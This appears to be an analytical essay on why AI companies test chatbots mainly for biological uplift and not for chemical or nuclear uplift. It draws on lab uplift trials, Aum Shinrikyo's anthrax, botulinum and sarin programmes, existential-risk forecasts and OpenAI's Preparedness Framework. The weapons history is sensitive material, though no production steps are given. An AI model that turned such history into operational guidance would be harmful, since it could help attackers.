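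The published result was weaker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Amazon staff, reports that RAND had 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw. The chatbots dated from the summer of 2023 and had their ordinary safeguards, so some teams lost time to refusals.

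In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use OpenAI's model GPT-4, in research versions that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern suggested that people who already knew some biology might benefit more than beginners.

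These studies are now out of date, since the models in them are far weaker than current ones. They were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. But they were the best controlled evidence available in early 2024, and they came after the briefing, the company commitments and the executive order.

### The laboratory trial of 2025, published in 2026

Planning on paper leaves out the skills that people usually learn at a laboratory bench. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, paid for a trial that would include those skills, with a contribution from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but the researchers made the final decisions.

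Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had no human guidance and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

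The tasks were harmless, but together they called on skills similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
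| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. AI seemed to make a clear difference only in growing cells. People with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner and, among those who attended nearly every session, significantly more often. They also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

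The trial's results make a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and tested the tasks separately instead of asking anyone to complete a whole project.

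Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

One explanation is that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, offers another, that the models gave bad advice. It looked at the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right materials and method before starting work. The original count was that 56 people with AI had chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had actually used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the others had failed before they needed any manual skill.

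This part of the problem may already have shrunk, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. That is a reason to repeat the trial with current models, but it is not yet evidence that novices would do better, because nobody can tell from transcripts how many of the people with good advice would still have failed in the lab.

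Novices did gain a lot from AI on work that needs only a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory result with another 2026 study, in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone across eight sets of biological questions. The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the tasks.

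### Whether the evidence or the attention came first

Nearly all of the controlled evidence on AI-enabled biological risk came after the risk had drawn attention. In 2023 the people raising the alarm had Gryphon's red teaming, its finding that models were improving quickly, and the judgement of experienced biologists, including Casagrande, who wrote that he had been "surprised and dismayed" by the chatbots' knowledge. This was a sensible basis for commissioning better studies, but a weaker one for putting biology ahead of other weapons, because Gryphon asked only about biology.

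Experts' expectations were also too high. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%.

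Learning the results changed their view of the danger only a little. The median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Such a small change is defensible, since the risk of an outbreak depends on much more than how well beginners do with last year's models. But it suggests that concern about biology did not rest mainly on measured uplift, and that measurements showing little uplift were unlikely to remove it.

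The companies did not lose interest either. The repaired version of the argument from harm predicts that priorities will change when estimates of uplift change. The weak results of 2024 were a fair test of that prediction, and biological testing expanded after them. Defenders can reply that models kept improving, that Anthropic's planning trials found clear gains in 2025, and that a contagious agent justifies caution even when the evidence is poor. These replies are reasonable, but they make the argument much harder to test.

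Much of what now makes AI's biological risk easy to measure is a result of the attention it received. When Casagrande briefed the White House, there was no standard virology test or large laboratory trial. Companies and philanthropists paid for both after deciding that biology was a priority. Biology did start with some advantages, such as DNA screening and a supply of consultants used to government work.

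### The briefing compared with the nerve agent experiment

Ekins reached the White House before Casagrande, but Casagrande's audience was better able to act on his warning. The White House was building a biological security staff, with people whose job included following up warnings like his. Casagrande also had an audience at Anthropic, which had approached him before the briefing. Few of the people Ekins addressed had any say over how companies tested chatbots.

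Timing helped Casagrande a great deal. Ekins had spoken before ChatGPT existed. Casagrande's demonstration came five months after its release, as the government was starting to negotiate commitments with AI companies, and the executive order soon gave officials a way to address their concerns. If the two demonstrations had happened in the opposite order, chemical weapons might have featured more prominently in the first company policies.

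The later warning was easier to understand and act on because it involved a chatbot. An official could picture a terrorist using one, and a company could test one by asking it questions. The test tubes also seemed to counter the objection that a design on a screen is far from a weapon, although they held only unassembled ingredients, which are also far from a weapon.

The clearest difference was in who was ready to do the next piece of work. Nobody was ready to turn Ekins's paper into a test, but by April 2023 Gryphon already had a contract with an AI company and a list of questions. RAND could run a comparison, SecureBio could write a benchmark, and funders were willing to pay for more.

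The greater attention to biological risk depended on both access to specialists and what the customer asked them to study. A lack of chemical knowledge does not fully explain it. According to Pandora Report, Gryphon's work on AI covered chemical as well as biological threats, so at least one firm with ties to AI companies could have made the case for chemical tests. The work for Anthropic that Casagrande described was about biology.

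The methods can be used for other weapons. Active Site has named chemical synthesis as a skill that a future version of its trial could measure. Amazon has already run a planning trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with help from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Nemesys had earlier used money from the AI Safety Fund to build a test about dangerous bacteria. Gupta and colleagues found confirmed, sizeable uplift in only one of the four areas, radiological weapons, which a company that tested only for biology would have missed.

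## Aum Shinrikyo's two weapons programmes and the argument from scale of harm

In September 2025, Anthropic based its case for putting biology first on contagion, which affects how many people an attack might kill, and on the falling cost of materials such as synthetic DNA, which affects how likely an attack is to succeed. It gave no figures for either effect. It described the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and added in a footnote that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk and even about whether anyone could estimate it. OpenAI also made severity a criterion for choosing which risks to track, so the argument matters beyond Anthropic.

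The argument from scale of harm can be partly checked against history. The most useful case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga school. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first promised to avert an apocalypse, but decided to hasten it after his party won almost no votes in the 1990 parliamentary election. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. It bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium for a bomb.

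In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the group's weapons work from interviews and correspondence with former members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study. The head of the biological programme declined to take part, so the team relied on his colleagues' memories and on a later genetic analysis of what the group had sprayed.

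The biological programme started first and failed completely. In 1990 the group produced hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, an extremely potent bacterial poison. It released the liquid between 20 and 40 times, at targets including the parliament, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

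In 1993 the group sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo and then from a truck. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not have them tested until after the sarin attack on the subway in 1995. The bacteria came from a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The group returned to botulinum toxin for a few more attacks, including one in a Tokyo subway station in March 1995, but these failed too. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick terrorists into wasting their time.

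The chemical programme did better than the biological one. In 1993 a member with a master's degree in chemistry made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin. The leaders then ordered 70 tonnes and built a factory, which eventually employed 100 members. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million. The factory never produced any sarin, and all the sarin the group used came from its laboratories.

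In June 1994 Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges who were about to rule on a case involving the group. A light wind carried the sarin towards nearby homes, where it killed eight people and injured 200. The judges survived. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

Counts of the injured in Tokyo vary widely. The figure of about 6,000 mainly reflects people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. An earlier account by Olson (1999) gives 12 deaths and just under 3,800 injuries, with nearly 1,000 people needing hospital care. Aum also used another nerve agent, VX, against individuals. Bleek writes that its assassination attempts with nerve agents always failed, but the chronology in the Danzig study includes one man killed with VX in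 December 1994. Including him, Aum killed 22 people with chemical weapons and none with biological ones.

### Why the chemical programme went further

Part of the explanation is that the chemist was good at his job, while the head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and was trying to work with bacteria. But Danzig and colleagues think general differences between the two kinds of weapon mattered more. A trained chemist could learn most of what he needed from publications, whereas growing and preserving dangerous bacteria took practical experience that nobody in the group had. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig on the chemist's advantage: "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Chemical ingredients also had ordinary commercial uses. The group could check whether its sarin was potent, but it never knew how good its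 biological material was.

The subway attack could have been much worse. In January 1995, after newspapers reported traces of sarin near the group's compound, the leaders ordered members to destroy their stocks. When they learned in March that the police were planning a raid, they had a new, weaker batch made in about two days. Danzig and colleagues therefore believe that people have underestimated what the chemical programme could do. One former insider told them that mass production had been only a few years away. Police pressure had also disrupted the programme in 1990, when three leaders were arrested over a land purchase and the group dismantled a chemical weapons site because it feared a search.

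Aum's record suggests that, in the 1990s, biological weapons were harder for a rich and determined group than chemical weapons were. Anthropic claims that this has changed, and the record doesn't rule that out. Bleek thinks the group most likely failed because it never obtained dangerous strains of the bacteria, and cheaper DNA synthesis might eventually ease that problem. But he adds that even with the right bacteria, the group would probably have struggled to grow them, and its crude equipment would have spread them badly. In 2012, Danzig and colleagues accepted that advances in synthetic biology could help an attacker, but still judged a starting culture far harder to get than chemicals.

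Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person, so the case provides no evidence about contagion, and even a successful biological programme would have given Aum weapons with local effects, much like sarin. Aum does show that a group can want to kill on an enormous scale. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks which existing terrorist groups have such ambitions and whether people are still fantasising about apocalyptic death cults. Aum was such a cult, although one example in several decades also suggests that they are rare.

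### Death tolls from past attacks

Aum's attacks were small compared with those by governments. The death tolls below for the larger events are approximate because investigators could not count all the dead.

| Event | Type of weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Biological | 5 |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Chemical | 8 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical | 13 |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Chemical | About 300 to 1,400 |
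| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Nuclear | About 110,000 to 210,000 |

Judged by past attacks alone, nuclear weapons would rank first and chemical weapons second. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The worst biological attacks of the twentieth century were Japan's in China during the Second World War, and they too were carried out by a state with laboratories and an army. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence scientist had sent the letters, so the only deadly case of the two seems to have involved an expert with access to a specialised laboratory.

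The argument for putting biology first therefore depends on natural pandemics. COVID-19 killed millions of people and the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions, which is good evidence that a contagious disease can do far more damage than any chemical attack so far. There is much less evidence about how likely anyone is to start a pandemic deliberately.

### Frequent small attacks and a very rare large one

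A common way to compare risks like these is by expected deaths, which means multiplying the number of people an event would kill by the chance that it happens. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that chemical attacks happen twice a year and kill 25 people each time, so that they cause 50 deaths a year. Suppose that a deliberate pandemic would kill five million people, and that its chance of happening in any one year is *p*. The two risks are equal when:

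*p* × 5,000,000 = 2 × 25

*p* = 50 ÷ 5,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

If the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 in 1,000, it causes 5,000 expected deaths a year, a hundred times as many as the chemical attacks. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, it causes five, a tenth as many. So someone who thinks a deliberate pandemic extremely unlikely can reasonably worry about it more than about chemical attacks only if its yearly chance is above the break-even point of 1 in 100,000.

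We can't tell from history which side of that point we are on. If the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 95% chance of going 50 years without one. Going 50 years without one would be only slightly more likely if the yearly chance were 1 in a million, although the expected deaths would be a thousand times lower.

The example also favours the argument for prioritising biological risk, because it assumes that every chemical attack is small. If an attack on the scale of Halabja, with 5,000 deaths, also happened once every ten years, it would add 500 expected deaths a year. The break-even chance of a pandemic would then rise from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. Aum wanted 70 tonnes of sarin, so a much larger chemical attack by terrorists is conceivable, although the group never solved the problem of spreading what it made.

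Chemical weapons do even worse when dangers are ranked by their chance of ending humanity. Some people who work on AI risk rank dangers this way because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. If chemical attacks became more common, chemical weapons could move up a ranking by expected deaths. They would still not belong on a list of extinction risks, because even two thousand attacks a year, each killing 25 people, would not end humanity.

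The argument from scale of harm may help to explain why chemical weapons received so little attention, rather than just somewhat less than biological weapons. But it doesn't exclude nuclear war, because some people think nuclear war could destroy civilisation or even end humanity.

### Leitenberg's criticism

Critics had complained about inflated estimates of the bioterrorism threat long before chatbots. Mauroni summarises a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons at the University of Maryland. Leitenberg argued that much writing on the subject used spurious statistics and predictions that nobody could know to be right. He thought this writing greatly exaggerated both the consequences of an attack and the ease of producing a weapon. An attacker would have to get every stage right, from finding a suitable strain to dispersing the product.

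Events after Aum partly support this criticism. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Others published surveys of what supposedly informed people expected. The predicted attack did not happen. But the predictions covered all four kinds of weapon, so their failure is not a reason to rank biological weapons below the others.

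How much Leitenberg's criticism matters depends on the size of the exaggeration. In the invented example, if the analyst's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic were ten times too high, the pandemic would still cause ten times as many expected deaths as the chemical attacks. If the analyst had also overestimated the pandemic's death toll tenfold, the expected deaths would be equal. Someone concerned only with extinction would still rank pandemics above chemical weapons after both corrections. The argument from extinction is therefore very resistant to evidence about terrorism, which is one reason to be cautious about it.

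Mauroni accepts that an AI model without safeguards could help with handling, growing and storing an organism, but thinks that getting the right strain and spreading it would remain large obstacles. He also asks why an angry loner would attempt any of this when guns are easy to buy. That is a good argument about typical killers, but it is weaker against the fear of a single unusual group that wants to kill millions, because guns cannot kill that many people.

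### What forecasters say about pandemics and nuclear war

If scale explains why nuclear weapons get less attention than biology, people who estimate such risks should generally rank nuclear war lower. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord does so in one well-known set of estimates. *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which Ord defines as human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the chance at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. If he is right, engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe, and scale could explain most of the difference in attention.

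The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced quite different estimates. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters who took part estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

Bridget Williams and the institute reported the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The table compares the median forecasts with Ord's figures.

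| Forecast | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Specialists in each field: extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | 0.8% | 4% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, and five times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Specialists in nuclear risk put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. Williams reports that every group in the tournament thought biological risks were less likely than nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe.

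She says the same about extinction, but the specialists' medians fit that claim less well, because the figure for engineered pandemics is higher than the one for nuclear war. The comparison is unreliable, since different specialists gave the two figures. Only seven biological specialists answered the final survey. The institute had recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that the biological group probably did not represent its field.

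These numbers deserve little confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports little change after four months of discussion. Such answers can also be sensitive to wording. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among people used to thinking about probabilities.

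Later results have not shown whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Those questions covered only a few years, and accuracy on them may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

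In 2022, Ord's estimates gave readers a strong reason to put engineered pandemics far ahead of nuclear war, while the superforecasters' estimates gave them a reason to do the opposite. The nuclear specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war was more than five times Ord's estimate of the risk of any existential catastrophe from it. Yet nuclear weapons are near the bottom by almost every measure of attention in AI safety. Scale alone can't explain this for anyone who accepts the tournament's ranking.

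### The risk that AI adds

Defenders of the argument from scale can still reply that an AI company should look at the risk its models add rather than the total risk. Most of the nuclear danger comes from weapons states already have, and a chatbot can't supply uranium or plutonium.

This reply justifies testing chatbots for help with biology before testing them for help with building a bomb, but it does not justify ignoring nuclear weapons altogether, because AI could also affect how states use their existing arsenals. Even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would matter if the superforecasters are right about the total. A company might reasonably say that governments are responsible for dealing with that danger, but this would not change its scale.

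For chemical weapons, the reply could even reverse the ranking, because AI could increase the smaller risk by more than the larger one. If the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic in the invented example is 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths are 500 a year, compared with 50 from chemical attacks. If AI made chemical attacks 50% more common, it would add 25 expected deaths a year. Raising the chance of a pandemic by 1% would add only five. AI would have to raise that chance by 5% to add as many deaths as it does through chemical attacks.

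Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* provides some evidence of how much AI might add to biological risk. In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts predicted that this risk would rise substantially if models reached certain levels on tests of ability. But the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that two safeguards together, one of them the screening of customers and their orders, would bring the risk back close to its original level.

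These are expert opinions about hypothetical models, not measurements, and the study did not include the same question about chemical weapons. Its findings also mix two explanations for the attention biology gets. The experts thought AI could add a lot of biological risk, which supports the argument from harm. They also thought known safeguards could remove most of that risk, which makes the problem attractive to work on.

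Aum's history can support the view that AI adds a lot in chemistry or the view that it adds little. The group's chemist learned to make sarin mainly from scientific publications. A language model is good at finding and explaining published information, so it might bring that knowledge to people without his training. The biological programme failed for lack of practical skills, which are harder to pass on in text, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no large gain for beginners. But someone with a chemistry degree did not need AI in 1993 and might gain little from it now.

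Secrecy was a problem for both programmes. Danzig and colleagues found that a small inner circle did most of the work, which protected the secret but kept the group from using people with better skills. A model could offer expertise without adding another person who might talk. Anthropic makes a related argument about biology, that AI can act as a research assistant and supply practical knowledge that is otherwise hard to find. Nothing in that argument is specific to living organisms. Finding out whether AI adds more risk in biology or in chemistry would require comparable trials in both.

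## OpenAI's 2025 criteria for choosing which weapons risks to track

OpenAI had no such trials to rely on when it decided how to rank the risks from each kind of weapon. In April 2025 it published five criteria for choosing which dangers to track and explained why it would treat biological, chemical and nuclear weapons differently. Outsiders can therefore check whether its reasons support its ranking.

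### A single category in 2023

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It had four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN. Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above medium after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still scored critical. A model would reach the high level for CBRN if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create any kind of threat.

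In 2023, OpenAI put the four kinds of weapons under a single heading but viewed them differently. It wrote that wider access called for drastic action, especially for biological and chemical weapons, because their materials were easier to get. Its examples came mostly from biology. The basic training it had in mind was something like an introductory undergraduate biology course, the defences it mentioned were vaccines, and its benchmark for a critical threat was a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 2025 ranking was therefore already partly visible.

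### The definition of severe harm and the five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version used the same economic figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands.

An ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

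- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario would cause severe harm as defined above.
- **Net new:** people could not already bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
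- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI compares its models with a world that had no capable chatbots. An ability still counts even if a rival's chatbot already offers it.

Tracking an ability obliges OpenAI to test each major release for it. If a model reaches the High threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the higher threshold, Critical, the company must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. An ability that could cause severe harm but misses one of the criteria can become a "Research Category". OpenAI promises to study these abilities, work on tests and publish summaries where it can, but sets no High or Critical threshold for them.

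OpenAI made biological and chemical weapons one tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to the research list and removed persuasion from the framework.

### Applying the criteria to each weapon

OpenAI did not publish a judgment of every weapon against every criterion. Table entries marked "stated" come from the framework, and those marked "inferred" are conclusions drawn from OpenAI's other remarks or from past attacks.

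| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Doubtful, because of physical barriers (inferred) |
| Measurable | Yes (stated) | Probably (inferred) | Not fully, outside a classified setting (stated) |
| Severe | Yes, possibly millions of deaths (stated) | Less than biological (stated), and doubtful for a small group (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
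| Net new | Yes, for novices (stated) | Doubtful (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, few defences (stated) | Yes, immediate (inferred) | Yes, immediate (inferred) |

Biological risk meets the criteria most easily, at least for contagious agents. OpenAI's worst case is a new agent that spreads easily and kills a large share of the people it infects, which could cause millions of deaths. A noncontagious agent like anthrax would meet the definition of severe harm less easily, but the biological category still includes it.

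Chemical weapons are included in the same way, and might not have qualified alone. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo killed or gravely injured far fewer than thousands of people, and states carried out the chemical attacks that killed thousands. OpenAI does not specify whether the victims must all come from one event. If they can come from several, it would take 80 attacks with 25 deaths each to kill 2,000 people. OpenAI describes the risk at the High threshold as terrorist attacks becoming more likely and more frequent, which suggests that it may count repeated attacks together. It is also uncertain whether chemical weapons are net new. Aum's chemist made sarin in 1993, so the new outcome would have to be that someone without his training could make it.

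Chemical weapons risk may therefore have received more attention because it shared a category with biological risk. OpenAI promised safeguards against both, but it might have put a separate chemical category on the research list with nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons are plainly severe enough to track, but OpenAI gave other reasons for moving them to its research categories: much of the necessary expertise is classified, a bomb needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". OpenAI did not say which criterion nuclear weapons failed. It wrote that research categories either need more work before they can be measured rigorously or do no direct harm themselves, and only the first description fits nuclear weapons. If a model did show signs of nuclear ability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards and consult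 US officials, allowing for the difficulty of handling classified information. It continues to build in refusals for high-risk questions about nuclear weapons and to test whether they work.

These reasons apply less well to radiological weapons. They spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the secrecy of bomb design is much less of an obstacle to studying them. OpenAI wrote only that its nuclear work would inform its work on radiological risks, and that it would prioritize nuclear risks because they were probably much more severe. Yet radiological weapons were the only area where Amazon's 2026 planning trial found confirmed, sizeable uplift, which is some evidence that companies can measure the radiological risk. Lower severity would have been a better reason for moving radiological weapons to the research list.

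OpenAI gave chemical weapons lower priority than biological ones because of severity, and nuclear weapons lower priority than both because of measurement. These are the company's published reasons, and the people who made the decision may have had others.

### Biological tests as a substitute for chemical tests

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it would build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but would prioritise biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. It would use the biological results as indicators for the whole category, so a model that does well enough in biology also triggers protections against chemical misuse.

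The greater severity of biological risk is a good reason to test for it first, but it doesn't affect whether a biological test can detect chemical ability.

The footnote is easier to defend as a precaution. General-purpose models tend to improve in many subjects at once, so a model that can guide a novice through virology can probably explain a good deal of chemistry. If models always reach the biological threshold first, the chemical safeguards will come into force early, and the main drawback will be some unnecessary refusals. OpenAI also leans towards caution in borderline cases. In 2026, it wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it had treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

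The arrangement fails if a model is better at chemistry than at biology. The WMDP team's unlearning experiment suggests how this could happen. Removing hazardous biology knowledge lowered one model's score on the biology questions to near chance but barely changed its chemistry score. Anyone who judged the altered model by its biology score alone would have underestimated its knowledge of chemistry. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, which keeps refusals from hiding what a model knows but doesn't help when a model has lost its knowledge of one field and kept the other.

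Before the unlearning, the same model had done much better in biology than in chemistry. This would fit the idea that AI is more capable in biology, though the chemistry questions may have been harder.

People can be skilled in one field, chemical or biological weapons, but not the other. Anyone who had judged Aum by its biological programme would have thought the group harmless. The steps in developing the weapons differ too. OpenAI described its biological tests as covering the stages of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Magnification has no close counterpart in chemistry, because chemicals do not multiply. Hersman and Nelson's objection to relying on pandemic tests for other weapons applies here.

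In 2023, OpenAI defended having separate categories partly by arguing that abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate. Biology and chemistry are much closer to each other than the fields it was comparing, such as hacking and persuasion, but the company would still need some evidence that abilities in the two improve at similar rates.

OpenAI also removed chemical threats from part of its definition of the most severe risks. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level by using connected equipment to produce a known or new CBRN threat from start to finish without human help. The 2025 version of that test covers only biological threats, so a model that could produce a known chemical weapon by itself would no longer meet it, although it would presumably reach the High threshold. OpenAI's policy measures for the Critical threshold include support for pandemic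 preparedness but nothing specific to chemical weapons.

OpenAI's later practice follows the footnote. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Judging by their names, which refer to subjects such as virology, protein function and how a coronavirus enters cells, all eight are biological. The addendum also has a section on medicinal chemistry, which it includes among the model's beneficial abilities. OpenAI could evidently measure some chemical skills, but it did so to show how the model could help drug researchers. The 2022 nerve agent experiment had shown that those skills are closely related to designing poisons.

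OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which covers a more general model, similarly has sections on the tests used to assess High and Critical "biological capabilities" but none with a matching chemical title. Its additional assessments or its joint modelling of biological and chemical threats may include some chemical work.

The blog post *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new tests in the card. One checks whether the model can predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments. Another required the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A third, on inventing computational methods, comes closest to chemistry because its subjects include molecular properties. So biological testing was still growing more elaborate a year and a half after the footnote.

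With modest effort, OpenAI could check its assumption that models will reach the risk threshold in biology before chemistry. Its framework distinguishes quick automated tests from "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, which it uses to confirm the quick tests' results. A chemical deep dive on several models of different strengths would test the assumption. Anthropic has run some chemical tests, so this is feasible. Until OpenAI publishes such a comparison, its use of biological tests for chemical risk rests on a reasonable guess that outsiders can't verify. A forum commentator noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework does not discuss the details of its tests, which makes checking harder still.

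### Whether the measurability criterion favours familiar risks

Requiring a risk to be measurable is sensible, because a company can't act on a threshold unless it can tell when a model has crossed it. But a large risk can also be hard to measure, and the requirement could steer attention towards dangers for which someone has already paid to develop tests.

OpenAI's wording of the criterion requires only that the company *can* build or adopt a test. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the tracked categories more narrowly, as established areas in which OpenAI had "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Biology had mature tests in 2025 largely because companies and philanthropists had been paying for them since 2023. A risk would look less mature simply because nobody had yet chosen to study it.

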